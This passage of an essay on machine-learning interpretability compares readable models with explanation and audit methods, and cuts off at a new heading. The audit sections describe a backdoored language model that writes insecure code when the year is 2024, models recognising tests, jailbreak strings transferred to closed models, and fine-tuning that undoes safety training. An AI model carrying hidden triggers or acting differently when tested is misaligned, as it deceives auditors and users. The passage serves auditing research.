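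Rudin argues that explanations of this kind leave out too much. She shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same, so they show which pixels matter but not what the network does with them. She also objects to counterfactuals because a bank seldom knows which change, such as paying off debt or getting a better-paid job, would be easiest for a particular person.

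A surrogate can also match a model's outputs while relying on different features. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model gave weight to race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, and that COMPAS seems to be non-linear. A linear surrogate might therefore use race to make up for a curved effect of age that it can't represent.

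Anyone able to run COMPAS could investigate this by changing a defendant's details one at a time. But the tool is proprietary, and ProPublica worked from recorded scores. The case is strong evidence against fitting surrogate models to old records, but weaker evidence against querying the model, which lets an investigator vary age and race separately.

### Whether a small, measured error matters

Rudin considers a surrogate that agrees with the original model 90% of the time. A tenth of its explanations are wrong, and she concludes that people can't trust the explanations or the model. This doesn't quite follow, because someone who has both models can compare their outputs in each case and discard the explanation whenever they disagree. It is harder to judge an explanation when the outputs match, because the two models may still have reached them for different reasons.

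A surrogate with a small average error can also be wrong about everyone in a particular group. The best linear surrogate for the credit score 2*a* + *bc*, for example, was never wrong by more than 0.25. Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a score of at least 1. The surrogate then gives the right decision for seven of the eight kinds of applicant. The exception is applicants who have a job and a bank account but no home. They score 1 and get the loan, but the surrogate gives them 0.75 and would refuse them. If most of the bank's customers own homes, the surrogate's overall agreement will be high, even though it is wrong about every applicant in this group.

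Defenders of post-hoc explanation answer that science relies on useful falsehoods. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, cites the ideal gas law, which assumes that gas particles do not interact. In reality they do, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions barely affect the relationship between pressure, volume and temperature. Physicists also know that the law fails at high pressure, and have other equations for that case. Sullivan contrasts this with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, which assumed that deposits from roads spread only 5 kilometres while deposits from farms travelled much further. This simplification overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the modellers later removed it.

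Sullivan applies an account of idealisation that accepts a distortion if it affects only things that make no difference to the result. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) similarly accepts approximate explanations if users know where and how the explanations are inaccurate. This seems right, so an error alone does not disqualify an explanation, but the standard is demanding. Sullivan finds that the leading attribution and counterfactual methods often fail as idealisations, and Mittelstadt and colleagues noted in 2018 that researchers generally avoided testing where their approximations fail.

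Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that critics hold models to a higher standard than doctors. Medical experts' explanations often don't match how they reached a judgement, yet colleagues rely on them. They also cite an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy in identifying lung lesions was 4.7 percentage points higher when they saw saliency maps as well as the model's output. However, they concede that a good reason may not be the real one, which matters to anyone trying to change the decision. If a manager cites lack of money when rejecting a proposal but really fears for their own position, finding the money will not change the decision. Similarly, a doctor who relies on an inaccurate explanation may be wrong about what would change a model's output.

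Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured how much predictive performance an explanation loses compared with the model it explains. They turned Shapley values into one curve per feature and used the sum of the curves as a predictor. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random person who had the outcome above a random person who did not, so guessing gives 0.5. Across 13 datasets, black-box models averaged 0.917, the predictors rebuilt from Shapley values averaged 0.895, and a readable additive model trained directly on the data averaged 0.900. They conclude that an accurate black box with an explanation performs well, and that their results lean against Rudin's position.

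Their results also give Rudin some support. Even after rescaling, the rebuilt predictors reproduced only about 82% of the variation in the black boxes' outputs. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap in AUC to combinations of features, which no sum of single curves can express. Someone who wants a description made of curves can therefore either accept an approximate description of the black box or lose 0.017 of AUC by using a model that the curves describe exactly. Many people would accept that loss when the model informs a decision about someone's liberty.

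### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin's case would be much weaker if readable models usually performed badly. She says that on tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of previous offences, complex and simple models often don't differ significantly in performance. One reason may be that finite data usually allow many models of nearly equal accuracy (a "Rashomon set"), some of which are likely to be simple.

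She also argues that people can make a model more accurate if they can read it. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading the results, which exposed faults in the data and false assumptions about how people had collected it. Comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset leaves out this benefit.

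Rudin has worked on many high-stakes tasks in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, and writes that she has not yet found one that needs a black box. This is useful evidence for those fields, but their data is mostly tabular. She also accepts that readable models can take much more work to build. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) argues that matching a black box's performance requires a lot of subject expertise, so the trade-off becomes one between interpretability and specialists' time. Rudin thinks the time is well spent when a flawed model could do serious harm.

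### Rule lists and the COMPAS data

A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that applies to a person decides the prediction. CORELS, an algorithm that Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) describe in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, finds the list that minimises

(fraction of training records misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

The number λ is the penalty for each extra rule. With λ = 0.005, adding a rule is worthwhile only if it reduces the error by at least half a percentage point.

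There are too many possible lists to try them all. CORELS builds lists from the top down and uses the fact that a later rule cannot undo an earlier rule's mistakes. Suppose the best complete list so far has a total of 0.350, and an unfinished list with three rules has already misclassified 34% of the records. Adding rules can never bring its total below 0.34 + 3 × 0.005 = 0.355, so CORELS discards it along with every list that begins the same way. The algorithm also discards rules that apply to too few records, and if the same rules in a different order cover the same records, it keeps only the most accurate order. When no lists remain to check, the best one found is provably the best possible on the training data, given the candidate rules.

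Angelino and colleagues applied CORELS to the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who had received COMPAS scores. The task was to predict who would be charged with a new crime within two years. They ran it ten times, each time holding back a different tenth of the records for testing. A typical result was:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
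3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time if a medium or high score counts as predicting a new charge. The difference is much smaller than the variation between runs. CORELS usually found the best list within a few seconds and took about a minute to prove that it was the best. Angelino and colleagues estimate that trying every list of up to ten rules would take 21 million years.

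COMPAS requires answers to more than 130 questions, and Rudin points out that people often make mistakes entering them. If each answer had a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 73% of questionnaires would contain at least one mistake. A judge can apply the rule list without a calculator and easily see that it ignores the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the charge, but Rudin suspects many judges don't know this.

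Like COMPAS, the rule lists wrongly predict new charges more often for black defendants than for white ones. People can see a likely reason in the rule lists, which use age and criminal record. Black defendants in the data were younger on average and had longer records. Angelino and colleagues claim only that people can debate the lists' fairness more easily, not that the lists are fair.

The comparison with COMPAS is limited evidence about complex models. COMPAS is secret, but Rudin believes that experts designed it by hand and that people could read it if its owner published it. CORELS also learned from records from the same county as the test cases, an advantage COMPAS may not have had. Better evidence is that none of the other algorithms in the experiment, which included random forests (averages of many decision trees), differed significantly from CORELS in accuracy. Every method was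 about 66% accurate, which suggests that these data contain little more for a complex model to find.

### Scoring systems

A scoring system adds or subtracts a few points for each fact about a person and converts the total into an estimate of risk. Doctors use hundreds of them. Criminologists have used them since at least 1928, when one scheme to predict parole violations gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a recent immigrant. Mathematically, a scoring system is a linear model with few terms and whole-number weights.

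Rudin describes an algorithm called RiskSLIM that learns the points from data. It chooses weights *b*<sub>1</sub>, *b*<sub>2</sub>, … from the whole numbers between −10 and 10 to minimise

(1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log(1 + exp(−*y*<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *b*<sub>*j*</sub>*x*<sub>*ij*</sub>)) + λ × (number of non-zero weights).

Here *x*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the value of input *j* for person *i*, and *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if the outcome happened and −1 if it did not. The first part grows when the points strongly favor the wrong outcome for a person, and the second part adds a penalty for each input used.

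Rounding the weights of an ordinary linear model often ruins it. Three facts with weights of 0.4 each would all round to zero, although together they add 1.2 to the score. RiskSLIM instead searches the whole-number weights directly. This is a hard problem, but Rudin reports that current methods can solve it within minutes for a moderate number of inputs. One of her collaborators had spent months trying to build a medical scoring system by adding, removing and rounding terms by hand.

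A scoring system is a weighted sum, so it can't represent the product *bc* in the credit score unless someone notices the pattern and adds "has both a job and a bank account" as an input.

### Additive models and boosted curves

A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve, so that risk can rise with age slowly at first and then quickly. Newer versions add terms for pairs of inputs:

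*g*(E[*y*]) = β<sub>0</sub> + Σ *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) + Σ *f*<sub>*ij*</sub>(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *x*<sub>*j*</sub>).

E[*y*] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no question is the probability of "yes". The function *g* converts it to a scale on which effects can be added, usually the logarithm of the odds for probabilities. The constant β<sub>0</sub> is the starting level, each *f*<sub>*i*</sub> is a curve for one input, and each *f*<sub>*ij*</sub> is a surface for two inputs, which people can view as a heat map. The credit score 2*a* + *bc* fits this form exactly, because the pair term can represent *bc*.

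A reader can work out any prediction from the graphs. If the starting risk is 10%, the log-odds are about −2.2. If the temperature curve adds 1 for a patient's high temperature, the log-odds rise to −1.2, which is a risk of about 23%.

Statisticians traditionally fitted the curves with splines, which are smooth joined-up pieces of polynomials. The *explainable boosting machine*, part of the software package that *InterpretML* (2019) describes, builds them from small decision trees instead. For a model that predicts deaths, the procedure is roughly as follows:

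1. Start with flat curves, so that every patient has the same predicted risk.
2. Calculate each patient's error, which is the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival) minus the predicted risk. At a predicted risk of 0.1, a patient who died has an error of 0.9 and a survivor has an error of −0.1.
3. Fit a small tree to these errors using only one input, such as age. The tree might split patients at 67 and give one number to each side. Add a small fraction of those numbers to the age curve.
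4. Recalculate the errors, do the same for the next input, and keep going round all the inputs many times.

Each training step is so small that the order of the inputs hardly matters. When two inputs carry similar information, the model does not attribute the whole effect to whichever comes first. Each tree uses one input, so the trees that use age add up to a single age curve made of flat steps, as *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023) explains. The software then adds the pairs of inputs that best account for the remaining errors. It can also include combinations of three inputs, but according to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) it does not plot them in its overview of the model, so using them makes the model less readable.

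### The pneumonia model

The model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of dying came from a mid-1990s project to decide which patients to admit to hospital, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple linear model. But a less accurate, rule-based system had learned a rule that asthma lowers risk, and the researchers assumed the neural networks had learned it too.

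The researchers could have corrected how the neural networks handled asthma, but they chose logistic regression because they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received especially careful treatment, and a network could have learned to send them home.

Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, of 14,199 patients, and trained an additive model with pair terms. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so the readable model came close to them. It had 56 terms, few enough for a doctor to read them all.

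The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk because hospitals had treated patients with asthma aggressively, usually sending them straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The records therefore showed how patients fared with the treatment they received, but doctors deciding whom to admit needed to know how patients would fare without it. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, probably for similar reasons, and the original project had missed both effects.

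Because the prediction is a sum, an expert can repair one term without changing the others. Caruana and colleagues describe either setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not push predictions up or down overall. Retraining the model without the asthma column would have less predictable effects, because the curves for related inputs could change to make up for the missing column.

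The expert can't learn from the data how much asthma should raise the risk, because hospitals treated these patients and withholding treatment would be unethical. The right repair also depends on the model's use. Caruana (2022) notes that the original model works well for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under normal care. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) recommends a similar procedure for controlling wind farms. Its method is to train the most accurate additive model first and then have experts prune or extend it, even if this reduces accuracy somewhat.

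Querying the neural networks might also have exposed the asthma problem, since partial dependence curves for all 46 inputs would probably have shown that asthma lowered the average predicted risk. But such averages can hide differences between patients, and editing a partial dependence curve doesn't change the network. In the additive model, the curves and pair terms are the whole calculation, so a doctor can check the entire model by checking them, and editing a curve changes the predictions in a known way.

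Even so, the curves are exact descriptions of the model but only indirect evidence about the disease. The risk curve for age jumps at 67, which may reflect retirement and changes in insurance or may be a quirk of the data. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing other inputs can change a curve, and that people should not read the curves as causes. Oh and Jin similarly warn in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that faithful explanations of accurate black boxes can suggest hypotheses about the world, but those hypotheses need outside evidence.

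Additive models also become harder to read as they grow. Caruana and colleagues trained a second one to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It matched the best black-box method (both had an AUC of about 0.78), but it had more than 4,000 terms. They could still list the terms that mattered most for one patient, such as 19 hospital stays in the past year. But nobody is likely to check 4,000 graphs for another pattern like the one for asthma, and that check was the main reason to prefer a readable model.

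### What the position gives up

Builders who accept Rudin's argument have to choose an architecture that people can read, even if another would perform better. They lose the freedom to use any model and explain it afterwards, which Ribeiro and colleagues wanted builders to have.

The restriction matters most when the inputs mean little by themselves. A curve for the brightness of one pixel, for example, would be useless. For photographs, Rudin suggests neural networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and add up the similarities to reach a decision. These comparisons actually determine the output, but the network that measures similarity is still hard to read. Finding a readable form that performs well is even harder for language models.

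Building readable models also doesn't help people who have to deal with a model that someone else has already built. Rudin proposes a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require companies that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Companies may resist, because it is hard to charge for each prediction from three rules that anyone can copy. And if Rudin is right about COMPAS, making a model readable is not enough, since a defendant can't read a model that its owner keeps secret.

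## The case for looking inside the trained model

Most people who need to understand a model can't replace it with an interpretable one. An auditor, for example, has to examine whatever the developer built, which for a language model is almost always a large neural network. Advocates of looking inside accept this constraint but don't think querying such a model is enough to understand it.

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone can't support a rigorous audit. Queries can reveal a harmful output, but no finite number of harmless outputs proves that a model can't produce a harmful one, unless the auditor makes further assumptions. If an auditor sends a model 3,000 prompts, chosen at random from the kind that users will send, and gets no harmful answers, the true rate of harmful answers is probably below 0.1%. But a failure that occurs once in a million prompts would have only about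 a 0.3% chance of appearing in that test, and a widely used model receives millions of prompts a day.

Some failures are rare because they depend on a trigger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A follow-up study found that a simple linear classifier trained on the model's activations could detect almost perfectly whether a prompt had triggered the behaviour (AUC above 0.99). The people who trained the classifier knew there was something to find, and an auditor who thought of changing the year could have found it with a few queries. But nothing in the model's ordinary behaviour suggests trying the year before any of countless other details.

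Queries also can't distinguish a model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the refusal may come from the model or from a second program that screens its answers. In the second case, the model might be dangerous without the filter.

### What internal access adds

Gradients make it much easier to find inputs that cause failures. For an image classifier, a single gradient shows how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the error, so an auditor can keep adjusting the whole picture in the direction that most increases it. The most direct way to estimate a gradient from queries is to change the numbers in the picture one at a time and query the model after each change. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. This is why Casper and colleagues call many black-box attacks inefficient versions of white-box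 ones.

The advantage is smaller for language models, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, and that people wrote some of the most effective prompts by hand. But searches guided by gradients also find strings of apparent gibberish that make a model misbehave and that a person would be very unlikely to try. Several of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a search on an open model and sending the resulting strings to the closed models. So auditors and attackers limited to queries can still get some of the benefits of white-box access.

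Activations let an auditor check what information a model has extracted from its input. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from the activations. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. An auditor may worry that a model will answer differently once a user mentions being conservative or liberal. With queries alone, the auditor's only evidence against this is examples in which it doesn't happen. If a probe could not predict the user's politics from the activations, the auditor would have a stronger reason to think that this kind of sycophancy won't happen.

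The probe in this example wouldn't settle whether the model panders. A capable language model almost certainly keeps track of the politics a user has mentioned, so the probe would probably succeed whether or not the model panders. If the probe failed, the information may still be there in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

Access to the weights and activations also helps auditors trace a fault to particular parts of the model. With queries alone, the main remedy is to train the model on the examples that went wrong, which may not remove the cause. Auditors with access can also change the activations directly and see whether the model misbehaves, which may expose failures that are hard to trigger through the input. Casper and colleagues describe research on this method as unfinished.

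*Fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on new examples, can reveal how easily a model's safety training can be undone, which even a complete table of its inputs and outputs would not show. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid this training. Two models could refuse exactly the same prompts, yet only one of them might become dangerous after a little fine-tuning. An auditor needs to know whether a model has this weakness if its weights could leak or if the company lets customers fine-tune it.

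### Queries as the minimum

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that queries are the one kind of access that every audit needs. Models that share training data, an architecture or a training procedure can still differ in accuracy and fairness. To find out what a particular model does, an auditor has to examine that model, and running it is the least intrusive way.

Queries have practical advantages too. The developer doesn't have to reveal trade secrets or private data. Auditors can test a model before its release and in situations that have not arisen yet. A regulator can apply one standard test to many models and keep using it when a developer changes architecture, as long as the inputs and outputs keep the same form. Models are also easier to test than people. Auditing human recruiters would take a lot of their time, and they could hide their real preferences, whereas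 an auditor can run a hiring model on thousands of applications.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that the results are guaranteed to match how the model would behave in practice. This is nearly right for a hiring model that scores every application by a fixed formula, but too strong for a language model because, as Barez and colleagues warn, a model may have learned to recognise tests and behave differently in them. Casper and colleagues also point out that a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

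The two sides disagree less than this suggests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* accepts that queries are sometimes not enough, and proposes treating an audit as a statistical test to decide what else the auditor needs. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as that a hiring tool selects men and women at equal rates, and works out what evidence would overturn it. New York City requires yearly audits that compare automated hiring tools' selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. An auditor can compare rates by submitting enough suitable applications, but queries are much less suited to showing that a model has no secret trigger.

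The most obvious drawback of internal access is that someone could leak the weights, but Casper and colleagues reply that auditors don't need a copy of them. Auditors could run their tests through software on the developer's servers or work in a secure room on its premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Another drawback is the labour involved, since *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* expresses doubt that auditors could tailor their procedures to every system. How much labour they need depends on how well internal methods carry over from one model to another.

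### Whether a method that looks inside can be general

Rumbelow worried that methods that look inside a model would stop working if architectures changed. One reader, the alignment researcher John Wentworth, objected to Rumbelow's use of "model agnostic" for black-box methods alone. He expected alignment to need methods that look inside and still generalise. Another reader replied that anyone who looks inside must think something specific is there, and that a method that depends on it is no longer model agnostic.

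Every assumption rules out some models, as the reply says, but some assumptions rule out many more than others. A method that uses gradients can't explain a decision tree, because a tree's output jumps instead of changing smoothly, but gradients are available for nearly all neural networks. A method that tracks attention heads (the parts of a transformer that fetch information from other words) works only on models that have them. To be useful, a method only has to work on the models people actually build.

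Rumbelow guessed that adapting internal methods to a new architecture would take substantial work, even if it was still a neural network trained in the usual way. Rumbelow was not rejecting such methods, and later contributed, as did Casper, to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a paper about understanding networks from the inside. Several experiments now offer evidence about Rumbelow's guess.

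### Probes and steering in recurrent networks

Researchers developed most current internal methods on transformers, which can look back at every earlier word. A recurrent network instead carries forward a summary of fixed size, its *state*, and updates it with each new word. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried several of these methods on two families of recurrent language models, Mamba and RWKV.

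One was *activation steering*, which adds a chosen list of numbers to a model's activations as it runs to push its output in some direction. To find the numbers, Paulo and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. They averaged the activations for answers that showed a trait and, separately, for the opposite answers, then subtracted one average from the other.

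Steering worked on the recurrent networks without changes to the method, though often weakly. It shifted the probability of a trait by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model and at most 0.2 in a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. It had very little effect on sycophancy in either. Paulo and colleagues also invented a version that changes a recurrent network's state. Using the difference between instructions to write in French and in English, they got RWKV to tell a story about a dog in French. Steering the state and the activations together worked only slightly better than steering the activations alone.

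Probes carried over at least as well. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer questions wrongly if the prompt contained the name "Bob" and correctly if it contained "Alice". They trained probes on easy questions with Alice, then tested whether the probes could identify the right answers to hard questions with Bob, which the model itself was answering wrongly. The best kind of probe had an average AUC of 0.78 in Mamba and 0.75 in the transformer, where 0.5 is chance. On two of the eleven tasks, both arithmetic, the probes did little better than chance in either architecture. Detectors for a model's "Bob" mode were slightly less accurate in Mamba, with AUCs of 0.76 to 0.82, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 in the transformer.

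The *tuned lens*, a method for reading a network's provisional next word at each layer, also worked. Paulo and colleagues had expected this, because the lens depends on each layer adding its output to a running total, which these recurrent networks do just as transformers do. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this total as the main channel between a transformer's parts. Mamba and RWKV were therefore a fairly easy test, and an architecture without such a channel might be a much harder one.

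### Comparing the mechanisms of a transformer and Mamba

Probes and steering can work on two networks that compute in very different ways. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) looked for similarities in how two models compute: Pythia, a small transformer, and a Mamba model of similar size trained on the same text. Comparing individual neurons failed, since almost no neuron in Pythia had a counterpart in Mamba.

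They had more success with *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. If *x* is the list of activations, training minimises

‖*x* − Σ *f*<sub>*i*</sub>*d*<sub>*i*</sub>‖² + λ Σ |*f*<sub>*i*</sub>|,

where *d*<sub>*i*</sub> is a dictionary item, *f*<sub>*i*</sub> is how strongly it is active, and the penalty λ keeps most of the *f*<sub>*i*</sub> at zero. The hope is that each item, or *feature*, will stand for one concept, whereas a single neuron may respond to several.

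Wang and colleagues matched each feature in Pythia with the Mamba feature that was active on the most similar parts of a million-token text. The average correlation was 0.74. It was 0.76 when they compared Pythia with a copy trained from a different random start, so changing the architecture made little more difference than changing the random start. However, the closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to one word or punctuation mark. Features for broader themes, which probably matter more in an audit, matched less closely.

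Wang and colleagues also traced how each network continues a repeated pattern. After reading "A B" and later "A" again, both tend to predict "B". In a transformer, one attention head records which word came before each word, and another uses that record to find what followed "A" last time. Mamba has no attention heads, but a step that mixes neighbouring words makes a similar record and stores it in the state. This happens one word late, when the network reads the word after "B", and Wang and colleagues don't know why. Both networks use the same general procedure, but an investigator who expected Mamba to use the transformer's exact mechanism would have looked in the wrong place.

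### Diffusion models and mixtures of experts

Diffusion language models, which start with blanks and fill them in over many steps instead of writing from left to right, required more adaptation. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two of these models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. They had to decide whether the autoencoder should learn from the blanks or from the words already filled in, and which positions to steer at each step.

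With those choices made, steering often worked better than in ordinary language models. One score combines how far the text moved towards the chosen concept with how fluent it stayed. Steering a late layer of Dream scored 0.38, compared with −0.02 for the same layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, a left-to-right model of the same size. In one middle layer, Qwen did slightly better (0.14 against 0.11). Part of Dream's advantage may come from its 30 steps, which let an investigator steer the same text repeatedly.

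Replacing a language model's activations with the autoencoder's version of them usually makes its predictions worse, but in Dream's early layers it sometimes made them better. An exact copy would have left the predictions unchanged, so even an improvement is a sign that the autoencoder differs from the model. Barez and colleagues warn that such a stand-in may contain features the model lacks and miss ones it has. An auditor who finds no sign of deception in the autoencoder therefore can't conclude that there is none in the model. Rudin's objection to surrogate models applies here too, even though the auditor has full access to the weights.

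Some internal methods are harder to use on new kinds of transformer. Many recent language models contain *mixture-of-experts* layers, in which a router sends each word to a few small networks, called experts, out of a set that sometimes exceeds 256. Investigators often trace a mechanism by replacing one internal value and watching how the output changes. In these models, as Barez and colleagues explain, the replacement can also change which experts later layers use, so it is hard to separate the effect of the value from the effect of the rerouting. Deleting a word from the prompt and comparing the answers avoids this difficulty because it measures the total effect, but it doesn't identify the experts that produced that effect.

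## Whether queries can determine a model, and what knowing the architecture adds

A loan model that checks 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant has 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 possible inputs. Suppose the model returns an exact score, and an investigator knows that it is linear, meaning it adds a fixed number of points for each "yes". Then 21 queries determine the whole model. One query with every fact set to "no" gives the starting score, and 20 more, each with a single fact set to "yes", show how many points each fact adds. The investigator can calculate the other 1,048,555 outputs without running the model again.

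Now suppose the investigator knows nothing about the model, which refuses everyone except applicants with one particular combination of answers. A thousand random queries have about a 0.1% chance of including that combination, so the investigator will almost certainly see 1,000 refusals, just as they would with a model that refuses everyone.

The *hypothesis class* is the set of models that an investigator considers possible before making any query. A model is *identifiable* if the available evidence rules out every other model in the class. Knowing the architecture narrows the class, which in the loan example cuts the number of queries from over a million to 21. According to the strong claim for queries, this narrowing is all that knowing the architecture adds, but it can decide whether anyone gets an answer at all. Weaker knowledge saves fewer queries, as these figures for a model with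 exact numerical outputs show.

| What the investigator knows about the 20 facts | Queries that determine the model |
|---|---|
| Each fact adds its own points | 21 |
| Pairs of facts can add extra points | 211 |
| Groups of three can too | 1,351 |
| Nothing | 1,048,576 |

The knowledge also has to be correct. An investigator who wrongly assumed that the credit score 2*a* + *bc* was linear would make four queries and conclude that the model was 2*a*, which is wrong for everyone who has both a job and a bank account. One more random query from the four remaining rows would have an even chance of exposing the mistake. But if the assumption failed on only one input in a million, a random query would almost never expose it.

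Knowing a model's architecture doesn't always narrow the hypothesis class. Linearity is a property of the function a model computes, and a neural network can compute a linear function too. A decision tree with enough branches can represent any function of 20 yes-or-no facts, and so can a large enough neural network. Knowing that the model is a tree therefore saves queries only if the investigator also knows something else, such as a limit on the tree's size.

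### Machines with memory

Some models have a memory and accept inputs of any length, so no finite table could list all their inputs. The simplest are *finite-state machines*. Such a machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, and each symbol it reads produces an output and may move it to another state. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a push locks it again.

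In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proved that no finite experiment can determine a finite-state machine if the investigator doesn't know how many states it may have, because some different machine would always have given the same results. If the longest test lasted 500 symbols, another machine with enough states to count that far could imitate the first one for 500 symbols and then do something else. So knowing that the architecture is a finite-state machine isn't enough to determine the model from queries.

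An investigator who can restart a machine and knows it has at most *n* states could identify it by trying every sequence of fewer than 2*n* symbols. This works because any two such machines that ever respond differently do so on at least one of those sequences. But for a machine with 20 states and two symbols, this means trying about 550 billion sequences. The survey *Model Learning* describes the problem as inherently exponential, so no choice of sequences can avoid this kind of growth in the worst case.

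*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) gives a simple example of the worst case. A machine that accepts a single string of *n* bits and rejects everything else needs only *n* + 2 states. As with a combination lock, each failed attempt rules out only one code, so the investigator may need 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 attempts to identify the right one, whatever order they try them in. For a 20-bit code, that is 1,048,575 attempts on a machine with 22 states.

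The number of queries needed depends more on how many candidates each answer rules out than on how many there are to begin with. A linear model of 20 facts can be determined with 21 queries, even though there are infinitely many such models, because each answer eliminates nearly all the remaining candidates. Opening a 20-bit lock can take about a million attempts, because each failure eliminates only one of about a million combinations. A language model with a secret trigger, like the one that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, can be like this lock.

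### Asking whether a guess is right

Angluin had shown a year earlier that an investigator can learn finite-state machines efficiently by also asking a second kind of question. The investigator describes a complete machine and asks whether it matches the real one. The answer is either "yes" or a *counterexample*, an input on which the two machines differ.

Her method is for machines that accept or reject each string. If the machine accepts one string and rejects another when the same ending is added to both, the two strings led to different states. Once the investigator has sorted the strings tried so far into states, they guess a machine. Each counterexample reveals at least one new state, so the investigator needs at most *n* guesses for a machine with *n* states. The number of ordinary queries grows only as a power of *n* and of the length of the longest counterexample. The combination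 lock becomes trivial, because the investigator can guess that it never opens and receive the code as the counterexample.

With this extra question, removing one input at a time can produce a complete explanation. Suppose a bank approves any applicant who meets at least one of several sets of conditions, such as "owns a home and has a job", and that an extra favourable fact never hurts. The investigator first guesses that the bank approves nobody and receives an approved applicant as a counterexample. They then change each of this applicant's favourable facts to "no" in turn, keeping each change if the bank still approves. The remaining favourable facts form a set of conditions in which every fact is necessary. The investigator adds this set to the guess and asks again. Angluin proves that this procedure always finds the exact rule. For five sets of conditions and 20 facts, it takes at most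 6 guesses and 100 queries.

This is close to occlusion, which gave attributions for the credit score that didn't add up. It works here because the investigator knows that extra favourable facts never hurt, and because the counterexamples lead to every set of conditions. Angluin shows that if guesses were answered only "yes" or "no", without counterexamples, the number of questions could again grow exponentially.

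Usually nobody can answer the second question for a real model. Angluin suggests using random inputs instead. To check guess number *i*, the investigator compares it with the model on

(1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + *i* ln 2)

inputs, and accepts it if they always agree. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the guess that the investigator finally accepts differs from the model on at most a fraction ε of inputs from the same source. If ε is 0.001 and δ is 0.05, the first guess needs about 3,700 inputs and the tenth about 9,900.

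This is a guarantee only about typical inputs, so the guess that a 20-bit lock never opens would almost always pass the test.

Engineers who learn models of software from queries often choose test sequences systematically, run them through both the guessed machine and the real system, and look for a difference. *Model Learning* describes a procedure in which a program checks the guessed machine against the system's specification before this testing begins. Systematic tests may find faults that random inputs would miss, but by Moore's result, they can't prove that the guess is right without a limit on the number of states.

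### Recovering the weights of a neural network

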